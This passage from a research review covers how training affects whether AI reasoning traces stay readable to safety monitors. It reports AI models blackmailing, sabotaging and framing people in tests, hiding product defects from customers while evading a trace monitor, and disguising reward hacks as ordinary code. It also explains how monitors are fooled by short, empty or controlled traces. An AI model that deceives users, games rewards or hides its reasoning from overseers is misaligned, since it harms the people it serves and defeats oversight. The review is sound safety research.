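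They also turned the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The researchers think this is because a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents, while training on a conversation may instead teach it that the assistant tends to invent answers to such questions. But the documents didn't fully make the constitution the model's own view. The trained models, like Claude Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

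The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them already trained on the documents, and trained each on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions trained on documents started out better and stayed better. But these tasks reward the same sort of conduct that the documents encourage, so the result is little evidence that the benefit would last through a long run of coding tasks with exploitable tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack where training rewards it.

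### Demonstrations that cover only the answer

A developer can train a model on answers alone in two ways. It can leave the trace out of the example, so the model learns to answer the prompt directly, or it can keep the trace as context but set mₜ to 0 for its tokens, so the model learns which answer should follow that reasoning. Neither method directly makes any trace more or less probable, but both can change traces indirectly because the same weights produce both traces and answers.

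The second way risks making a model's actions depend less on its reasoning. Suppose a model plans a hack in its trace and carries it out, and the developer replaces the code with an honest solution but keeps the trace. The example now teaches the model to write honest code after planning to cheat. If enough such examples weaken the link between reasoning and action, a monitor would raise false alarms about plans the model doesn't carry out, and might miss misconduct it never planned in writing.

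Kutasov and colleagues used the first way. They switched off Claude's extended thinking, so their demonstrations contained no trace and any reasoning appeared in the answer a user would see. Most of their comparisons started from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Demonstrations | Size | Misbehaviour after training |
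|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The demonstrations in the second row had surprisingly little effect, given that each showed the right choice in a situation much like the tests. In a published example, an AI that assesses damage to ships considers sabotaging a rival system. It decides against it, but much of its answer explains how dangerous the rival is.

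To get better answers, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt when generating the examples, then deleted it before training. The most effective instruction described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, strongly opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. In an answer generated with this instruction, the AI treats changing performance data as falsifying records and looks for a proper channel to raise its objection. Both answers reject the misconduct, but this one gives reasons that would also apply in other situations.

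The advice in the last row is less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number. It asks what went wrong in an earlier automated response that cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing automation first where its actions are easy to reverse.

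These 3 million tokens worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests. Much of the effect came from the last step in preparing the data, in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the starting rate, so using advice as the topic was not enough. The comparison supports their view that explaining why an action is right teaches more than showing the action, but rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

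They also ran a broader automated assessment, in which the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not on these separate measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the larger of the two released models that trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had trained on the newer kinds of data. A developer who trains on cases like the test can therefore lose a warning sign while most of the danger remains.

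Training on answers also changed how the model reasoned in the blackmail test. Before the advice training, models that chose blackmail often described it as a way to protect their assigned goal. In an example from after the training, the model lists five options and rejects the first, blackmail, as "a fundamental betrayal of basic ethical principles". Such reasoning helps a monitor that reads the whole trace, but a monitor that only looks for mentions of blackmail would flag a model that behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues measured behavior and knowledge of the constitution, not monitorability, so one pair of examples is weak evidence about whether traces became more or less informative.

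### How far alignment training carries over

Seven months later, another Anthropic team, which studies the internal workings of the company's models, gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team now spends much of its time investigating the causes of such behaviour.

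Like Lindsey, Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test generalized poorly. They differ more on how much to expect from the better data. *Teaching Claude Why* presents measured improvements, but on a limited set of tests and mostly in small and medium-sized models. Lindsey's statement is a broader judgement from people who investigate failures in newer models, not a controlled comparison of training sets.

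Both could be right. Documents and advice may give a model sound principles for conversations and ethical dilemmas without preventing a habit that reinforcement learning rewards thousands of times in another setting. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this when they added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts to reinforcement learning tasks built around harmful requests. The model did not need the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemma tests improved faster than when it trained only on the plain conversations. Small changes in the setting can apparently affect how widely a model applies what it has learned.

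If good conduct carries over only partly, developers still need to detect the exceptions, so they also need to know how alignment training affects the reasoning trace.

### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment trains directly on traces at one stage and hides them from the grader at the next, which makes it a boundary case. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) as a way to teach reasoning models the company's safety rules. It works roughly as follows:

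1. The developers put the relevant rules in the prompt. A model then answers a user's request and refers to the rules in its trace.
2. A judge model, which has the rules too, scores each example. At this stage it can read the trace, and the developers keep only high-scoring examples.
3. The developers delete the rules from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the trace and the answer. The model learns to recall the rules and apply them without seeing them.
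4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores new attempts, but sees only the request and the answer.

In the third step, mₜ in the loss above is 1 for both the trace and the answer. The reward in the fourth step is computed without the trace, because OpenAI wanted to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

To test whether both stages mattered, the researchers compared models given safety data in both supervised training and reinforcement learning, in only one of them, or in neither. The models with safety data in both stages did best at refusing forbidden requests, following the rules on how to respond, and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Models with safety data in only one stage did worse than these but better than models with none. The researchers think that supervised training gives the model a strong tendency towards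 safe reasoning, and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to use that reasoning more effectively.

This ablation removes whole stages, so it can't show how much of the benefit of supervised training came from the reasoning. To measure that, the developers would also have to train a model on the same answers with the trace tokens masked. The ablation also didn't test whether the traces remained useful to a monitor, because it measured only conduct.

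OpenAI has since used the method for more than refusals, for example in experiments to reduce scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend).

The main argument for the method's safety is that none of the examples conceals bad conduct, so training doesn't reinforce concealment the way OpenAI's penalty on traces did. In a good deliberative alignment example, the trace cites a rule and the answer follows it, and training makes the model more likely to produce the two together. A principled trace can raise the later judge's score only if the reasoning leads to a better answer.

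The worry is that the model learns what acceptable reasoning looks like and keeps writing it even when its conduct changes. Imitation trains two probabilities, as the logarithm of their product shows:

log π(z, y | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(y | x, z)

The first term on the right concerns writing a trace that cites the rules, and the second concerns acting on that trace. Later training can change the second term without changing the first. Something similar may have happened in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, where traces still discussed a word limit that the answers exceeded. A model that had learned to cite safety rules in every trace could in principle keep citing them while its answers broke them.

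Training can improve a model's conduct while making a monitor less effective. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 of 100 runs. Its reasoning trace mentions the rule in 72 of the 90 runs that follow it and in 1 of the 10 that break it. A simple monitor that flags every trace without a mention catches 90% of the violations and passes 80% of the clean runs, for a g-mean² of 0.72. After training, the model breaks the rule in only 2 runs but mentions it in all 100. The same monitor now flags no runs, so it misses both violations and scores zero.

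A better monitor would check whether the action follows from the reasoning. This might work well if the model has to apply the rule to a complicated case before acting, and less well if it has only learned to recite a paragraph first. If the judge that selects training examples rejects traces that openly consider breaking a rule before deciding against it, the model will see few examples of such candid reasoning. Accepting these traces would give the model less reason to avoid them.

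### Documents that tell a model its trace is read

In a 2026 experiment, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels found that training only on documents, none of which contains a trace, can make a model's traces much less informative. They first trained models on documents that taught them to hide known product defects from customers, then made two copies of each model. They trained the control copy on more documents about hiding defects, and the other copy on documents about a monitor that reads the trace, flags signs of such deception and has the model shut down if it finds any. Both copies trained on the same total number of documents.

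In all eight models tested, the copy that had learned about the monitor deceived customers undetected more often. For gpt-oss-120b, undetected deception rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of the cases in which the product had a defect. A breakdown of all its responses, including those about products without defects, shows that the change was in detection:

| gpt-oss-120b | Deceptive and detected | Deceptive and undetected |
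|---|---|---|
| Trained only on documents about hiding defects | 44.7% | 1.7% |
| Also trained on documents about the monitor | 12.0% | 25.7% |

The copy that knew about the monitor deceived customers in about 38% of responses, compared with 46% for the control. But the monitor caught only about a third of that copy's deception, compared with 96% of the control's.

The model could have escaped detection by no longer reasoning about the task. Haskins and colleagues tested this by switching off reasoning in both copies. The copy informed about the monitor then deceived customers in 16.6% of responses, compared with the 25.7% in which it had deceived them undetected with reasoning on. Its trace therefore seems to have helped it deceive while revealing less. Another model assessed whether each trace could have come from a case with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the control's traces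 but only 38.4% of the informed copy's, which often contained general remarks about what to share with the customer instead of any mention of the defect.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* offers some confirmation by repeating the training recipe on gpt-oss-120b. The resulting model denied the defect in 55.6% of relevant cases, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. Further training reversed most of the damage.

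The effect was smaller on a harder task in which the model had to build a complete command for stealing credentials. For gpt-oss-120b, knowing about the monitor reduced detection by 7.4% on turns when the model was stealing credentials, and by 22.5% on other turns. As the argument from necessity predicts, the model could easily stop mentioning its secret task when it didn't need to, but struggled to hide reasoning it was using.

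Among the eight models, those with more control over their traces, tested with instructions such as to reason in the third person, tended to show larger drops in detection (a correlation of 0.80). Eight models are too few to generalize from, but the result fits the idea that a model needs both some control over its trace and a reason to use it.

Penalising reasoning traces also did more harm when the model had been given information about the monitor. Haskins and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on programming problems with a loophole, and penalised traces that discussed rewriting the tests. Copies previously given information about the monitor learned to hack undetected about 40% faster than the controls, although both started with similar hacking rates. A developer who tests a penalty on a model without such information could therefore underestimate how quickly the penalty will cause obfuscation.

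These results don't establish that the model was hiding anything on purpose. A reader of the researchers' summary pointed out that the model already had instructions not to confirm internal information to outsiders. It might have applied the same rule to its trace once it believed that outsiders read it. The researchers also accept that the model may have learned to avoid certain concepts without reasoning about the monitor. Anthropic uses the term out-of-context reasoning for changes in behaviour that depend on facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention. The monitor does worse whether the model reasons in this way or only avoids the concepts, and telling the two apart would require evidence such as the model's internal activations.

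Ordinary training would probably have a weaker effect. The documents in this experiment were far more concentrated than they are likely to be in general training data, and they combined information about the monitor with a threat of shutdown. The models had also already learned to deceive, and the monitor was simpler than a developer's best system. Haskins and colleagues say their results show that obfuscation can arise this way, not that it is likely in current models. They suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of training data, or making models less able to control their traces. Excluding all such documents could be hard, because researchers publish their work on monitoring and developers want models that can help with it.

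## Measured effects of outcome-based reinforcement learning on monitorability

Most of the damage described so far came from additions to ordinary training, such as a penalty, a faulty test or documents about a monitor. To measure the effect of outcome rewards alone, researchers test the same model at successive points in its reinforcement learning. In most of these comparisons, a monitor detects at least as much at the end of training as at the start. The results are less encouraging when researchers measure whether the model's answer depends on its trace, or when the reward also favours short reasoning.

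### OpenAI's tests of frontier training runs

For *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues built a set of 13 evaluations, which together contain 24 environments. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's own account of the work, sorts them into three types:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the trace why the answer changed.
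- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to tell which one the model used.
- In an outcome-property test, the researchers can measure some property of the output, such as whether the code subverts its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The questions with hints, the maths problems with listed solutions and the impossible coding tasks described earlier are examples of the three types. Many of the tests involve no misbehaviour. These will remain usable if models come to misbehave too rarely to provide examples, but OpenAI considers it an open question how well they predict real failures.

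OpenAI had several reasons to think that reinforcement learning might make reasoning traces harder to monitor. Length limits encourage a model to reason less, a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low rewards, and randomness in training may cause the text to drift. OpenAI tested checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from two of its frontier training runs. Monitorability rose in the first training steps and then changed little.

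This is the most direct evidence about models of that size, but it comes from only two runs, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs could still damage monitorability. The ICML 2026 abstract omits the result. Scores also varied between kinds of behaviour, and were very low on Scruples, which tests whether traces reveal that a model is telling users what they want to hear.

### Longer traces and smaller models

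Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. This suggested that developers could get more monitorability without changing how they train, by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, whereas a smaller one might need to write more to reach the same answers.

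To test this, the researchers trained models whose pretraining compute (the computation used in learning to predict text) varied a hundredfold. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and compared the models at settings where they were about equally capable. A small model with high reasoning effort was usually easier to monitor than a large one with low effort. A developer who chose the small model would use more computation on each answer and might lose a little capability, which is another form of the monitorability tax.

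The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. They also measured capability on tasks similar to the training tasks, so the small model might do worse on unfamiliar work. The comparison leaves out the time a user has to wait.

To get more text from a model that had already answered, the team also asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. They then showed the monitor the trace that the model wrote before replying. This improved detection, especially when the original reasoning was short. Showing the monitor only the reply helped less, so the traces revealed more than the replies to the user.

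### Gains early in training and the data behind them

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied the early rise in monitorability in two small open models that could already reason at length, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers in the right format, and varied the training data. To test monitorability, they added hints to test questions and scored a monitor with g-mean², leaving out tests in which the hints changed fewer than 5% of the answers.

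| Training data | Largest gain in g-mean², steps 0–300 | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The figures are averages over both models. The middle column somewhat exaggerates the gains because it compares the starting model with the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would make the best of several checkpoints look better than the start. But the differences between kinds of training data are informative. Training Qwen3-4B on science made its traces slightly less monitorable even on science questions, and much less monitorable on code questions and on a test of whether it was deliberately underperforming.

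Instruction-following tasks, in which the answer has to meet stated constraints, improved monitorability most consistently, even when they were introduced late in training. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, then for 600 on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B's best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a copy trained without instruction-following data. The smaller model's best score was 0.57, compared with 0.42. The extra steps could explain part of this difference, though further training on the other data had added little.

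Greater ability did not explain the gains in monitorability. Across checkpoints, task performance correlated only weakly with monitorability, and the sign of the correlation depended on the model and the subject. Training the smaller model only on instruction following made its traces easier to monitor but made it considerably worse at other tasks. Checkpoints that were better at following instructions did not have more informative traces, so the training itself seems to matter more than the skill.

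Xiong and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to reinforcement learning concentrating the model's probability on fewer ways of responding, which lowers the entropy of its text. Checkpoints with lower entropy usually had higher monitorability, with a correlation of −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. This could also explain why training on very hard problems helped so little, since a model that is seldom rewarded has few successful responses to concentrate on. After 400 steps on maths problems that the smaller model rarely solved, its average score was 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems. However, these correlations are between checkpoints of the same few runs, and many other things change during training.

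The researchers also measured attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier text when it writes a token. In the more monitorable checkpoints, the trace and the answer both drew more on the prompt, and the answer drew less on the trace. This finding also raises a concern about the test. Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that pays more attention to its prompt may mention the hint more often and so score highly, even if its answer doesn't depend on its trace.

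As a check, Xiong and colleagues replaced the conclusion of a prepared trace and measured whether the answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did well on the hint test mostly did well on this one too. Results for the smaller model were mixed outside maths. Attention imperfectly shows what causes an answer, so the early gain may include some stronger reliance on the trace. Narrower behaviour is a better explanation for the gain, however.

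In a larger model, the same kind of training at a later stage did not significantly improve monitorability. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested published checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter open model, from each stage of training. They placed a wrong answer in the information around a question and, when the model adopted it, checked whether the model acknowledged its influence in the trace. The model did not acknowledge it in 43% of these cases after supervised fine-tuning and 57% after preference training, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards then brought the figure to 51%, which is not a significant change.

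The fine-tuned model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint pointed to a different one, and openly switched to the hinted answer. In one case it wrote that it would "go with B, but I'm not sure why". After preference training, it tended to look for an argument that led to the hinted answer and present it as its own. Reinforcement learning did not remove this tendency, but it reduced how often the model followed hints, from 15% of attempts to 10%.

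### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Yu and colleagues, whose work on 40 puzzle tasks came up earlier, did not use a monitor to look for anything. They cut the trace off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the result with its answer after the full trace. Their score for causal importance is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the trace, p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens, and JS is a measure of distance that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model would have given the same answer before writing anything, the score is close to zero.

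This score fell on 19 of the tasks and was below 0.1 on 18 by the end of training. A second measure, based on whether another model can reach the same answer from the trace with or without seeing the question, fell on 17. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

The likely reason is that many of the tasks didn't require written reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended up low, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than those that wrote traces. On the remaining tasks, the copies that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate.

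The starting model also matters. Xiong and colleagues used models that had already learned to write a trace before answering, unlike the models Yu and colleagues used. On eight of the tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 64 traces from a stronger model, with the answers left out. After the same reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05.

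*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a similar decline in models that answer questions about images. A judge model checked whether each trace agreed with the answer that followed. Agreement generally fell during reinforcement learning and changed independently of accuracy.

### Rewards for short reasoning

Long traces take a lot of compute, so developers often reward a model for writing less. The score then depends on the trace's length but not its content.

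In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty on the number of words in a model's reasoning and found no consistent effect on monitorability. The models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words and a simple word count finds very few. This could make the traces harder for a person to check, though not for a monitor that reads Chinese. The study also rewarded the model when a monitor judged it correctly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes the gains as limited and inconsistent, and suggests that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little information about how to change its text.

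In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of applying a length penalty on the same 2,223 competition maths problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model.

- ThinkPrune cuts every attempt off at a fixed length and then rewards correct answers.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and subtracts points for missing it in either direction.
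- The group penalty compares attempts at the same problem. A correct attempt of n tokens earns 1 + β × (0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)), where n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group and β sets the strength of the penalty.

ThinkPrune stops pushing the model towards shorter attempts once they fit within the token limit, but the group penalty continues indefinitely because it scores attempts by their length relative to each other. Three correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens earn bonuses of 0.5β, 0 and −0.5β, and so do three of 100, 200 and 300 tokens.

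Lewis-Lim and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could still tell when something in the prompt had swayed the answer. In one test, the prompt revealed the user's views. No trained model's g-mean² score was more than 0.08 below its original's, even with traces up to 70% shorter, because the shortest traces still began by summarising the user's profile. In the other test, a medical question came with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain answer. Most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but those of models instructed to use only 512 tokens of reasoning fell by more than 0.2. For Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

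The loss depended on how much the traces had shrunk, not on their final length. The OLMo model with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Heavily compressed traces failed in two ways. Some left out the remark, as happened with Qwen3-8B. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the remark in 40% of the cases where the model gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Other traces mentioned the remark but used it to support a medical argument, as if the model had reached the answer alone and the colleagues merely agreed.

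The researchers also tested faithfulness by measuring how much a trace helps another model predict answers to similar questions. The score is the gain in the predictor's accuracy as a share of the largest gain possible. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the trace and 79% with it, accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 0.3.

This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and length setting. Most of the fall came from the models' answers, not their traces. A trace can't predict a model's choices if the model answers the same question differently each time. The original OLMo model, for example, predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost none of the others. With a target of 1,000 tokens, it still named glucose as the main factor but no longer followed it reliably, and its score on this task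 fell from 77% to 12%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with the originals, not with copies trained on the same problems without pressure on length. Some of the changes may therefore come from the maths training itself.

Shorter traces can also leave out steps without hiding anything a monitor is looking for. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes training gpt-oss-120b with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. A judge model then rated each trace out of 4 for whether it was readable and contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. After 200 steps, the combined rating had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of hard science questions, from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition maths, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader set of exam questions. These losses on harmless tasks were modest, but the loss was worse in Google DeepMind's coin-flip experiment, where abbreviations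 replaced the steps the monitor was looking for.

Allowing longer responses during training doesn't necessarily make a model easier to monitor. When Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the smaller model's average monitorability after training fell from 0.36 to 0.29. They interpret this as a sign that a higher limit may encourage rambling. OpenAI's finding that longer traces are easier to monitor mostly concerns the effort setting of a finished model, not the length limit used in training.

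### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Reward | Measure | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two frontier runs | Outcome | Detection, 13 evaluations | Early rise, then little change |
| Xiong and colleagues | 1.5 and 4 billion parameters | Correct answer and format | Detection of hints | Early rise that depends on the data |
| Dhoot and colleagues | OLMo-3, 32 billion | Correct answer | Unacknowledged hints | No significant change |
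| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Correct answer | Causal importance | Fall on 19 of 40 tasks |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A reasoning model | Outcome with word penalty | Detection | No consistent effect |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | Correct answer with length pressure | Detection of influences | Small loss, larger under heavy compression |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | The same | The same | Prediction of related answers | Fall in 11 of 15 settings |
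| *Monitorability Is Trainable* | gpt-oss-120b | Correct answer with length penalty | Judged completeness and readability | Small fall |
| Yan and Hewitt | 20 to 120 billion | Output reward that contradicts the task | Detection of hacks | Low throughout |

The favourable results mostly come from training that did not reward the model for leaving information out of its trace. Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers to ordinary questions and added the hints only when testing. Drori and colleagues penalised admissions in the output, which creates an incentive to leave them out of the trace. Yan and Hewitt had no such penalty, but their reward contradicted the instructions, and the more capable of their two monitors achieved an average g-mean² of only 0.13 for detecting hacks. It scored just 0.09 higher than the weaker one, which suggests that the information was missing from the traces,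 not just hard to find. Frontier training presumably contains both sound and faulty tasks, so OpenAI's flat average could combine gains on one kind with losses on the other.

The findings also disagree partly because some tasks need written reasoning and others don't. Dhoot and colleagues gave eleven models both simple hints and hints that took some work to decode, such as a sum whose remainder identified the wrong answer. All eleven followed the simple hints more often than chance, often without saying so. Most of them followed the harder hints without saying so only about as often as chance. The experiment can't show whether the models were unable to decode the harder hints silently or were just less willing to use them once they had written them out.

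Xiong and colleagues found that their models were easier to monitor on easy questions than on hard ones, which seems to be the opposite result. But in their tests the difficulty was in answering the question, and following the hint took no effort. When a question is too hard for a model, it has little reasoning of its own to write and can still give the hinted answer.

Models also write down more of their reasoning than they need to. Dhoot and colleagues measured how well each model could decode each kind of hint without a trace. Even where a model could do so easily, it followed the hint without mentioning it in at most 30% of cases. Because models don't need to mention these hints, later training could stop them from doing so.

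The studies also measure different things. A trace can mention a hint, and so satisfy a monitor, even if the model would have given the same answer without writing anything. A trace can also influence the answer without alerting a monitor. Yan and Hewitt took traces from models that had learned to exceed a word limit and gave them to a model without that training. It then exceeded the limit about as often as it did when given traces that openly stated the faulty reward. The original traces listed many topics to cover, which led to a long answer but seldom alerted the monitor.

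The losses Yu and colleagues found are therefore compatible with OpenAI's steady detection scores. Detection is the more relevant measure for catching misbehaviour in a current model. Causal importance is a better guide to how long detection will last, because a model loses no reward if it stops writing text that its answers don't depend on.

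## Why newer models' traces reveal less without any reward on them

Monitorability stayed fairly steady within the two frontier training runs that OpenAI tested, but it can fall from one released model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that Astra's reasoning traces revealed substantially less to a monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was fairly confident that significant direct pressure on the traces had not caused the drop.

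### Shorter and emptier traces

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, compares the two models on Guan and colleagues' evaluations and three newer tests. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both. OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared g-mean² at different trace lengths, because longer traces are usually easier to monitor.

On average, Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed for long traces. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. Its traces often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, where its traces were much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

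Empty traces can lower the score even if the model disguises nothing. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and passes 90% of clean ones when the trace has content, but passes every run with an empty trace. If 5% of traces are empty, its g-mean² is about 0.77. If 30% are empty, the score drops to about 0.59, although the remaining traces are as informative as before.

When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on the impossible coding tasks, on SHADE-Arena and on health questions with missing evidence. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In those two tests, changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the changes. Dhoot and colleagues found that OLMo-3 behaved similarly after preference training, presenting arguments for a hinted answer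 as its own.

Astra's shorter traces on the impossible coding tasks were also less direct. They often described a reward hack as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol's more openly described getting around a constraint. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't treat it as clear evidence of deliberate obfuscation.

Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This was partly a real improvement, since Astra's final answers to the health questions more often acknowledged the patient's opinion, even though its traces concealed that influence. But on SHADE-Arena, the monitor did better because Astra was worse at hiding a leak of confidential figures, rather than less inclined to hide it. On the impossible coding tasks, the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. A monitor that read both traces and actions generally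 did worse on Astra, so the more revealing actions did not make up for the less revealing traces.

This makes some of the evidence that Astra is better behaved harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. It identified misbehaviour by judging the traces, so part of the 53% reduction could be because Astra's traces reveal less. Tests that score the actions themselves avoid this problem. In one, the models faced very difficult security exercises and could cheat by attacking a system outside the exercise. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

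### Control over the trace

OpenAI also tested how well models can control their traces, using CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lower-case letters. Long traces are harder to control than short ones, so OpenAI again compared traces of similar length. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three question sets that OpenAI reported and for all eight types of instruction.

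In one example, the prompt told the models to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to comply, then reasoned in its usual style. Sol wrote a mostly symbolic calculation instead of sentences. Astra wrote the derivation in alternating case from the start. All three got the right answer.

Another instruction was not to think about the question at all. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then correctly named the official the question asked about. This question needed only a remembered fact, so Astra could fill its trace with something else and still answer correctly. The physics example is more relevant to monitoring because the model controlled the form of text that also contained its working.

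OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside text about something else. Being able to control the form of a trace therefore does not yet seem to be enough to disguise a long plan. But this limit helps a monitor only on tasks where the model has to write out its reasoning, and Astra had to do so less often than earlier models.

### Solving problems without a trace

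With reasoning switched off, Astra could complete many more kinds of task than its predecessors. Some required an immediate numerical answer, so the model couldn't move its working into the output. OpenAI considers this ability a problem for monitoring because monitors can inspect only a model's actions when it acts without a trace.

UK AISI measured this no-trace capability with maths problems, rating each by the time a person would need to solve it. The system card reports a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model. UK AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate, because Astra could have remembered some answers if it had seen the problems or close copies during training. The institute also had limited time and couldn't complete its evaluations of Astra's monitorability as an agent.

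The institute's December figures are similar. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

Both comparisons show a large jump. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the no-trace horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year. Going from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes takes about 3.1 doublings, and going from 6 to 40 takes about 2.7, so either jump would represent around three years of progress at the earlier pace. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different test sets, and contamination would make Astra's jump look larger than it was.

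OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra to customers with reasoning switched off. This keeps a less monitorable mode out of use but makes the result harder for outside researchers to check.

### OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how decisions about pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models affect a model's no-trace capability and trace controllability.

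Models reasoned better without a trace when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase trace controllability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale towards more intelligent systems.

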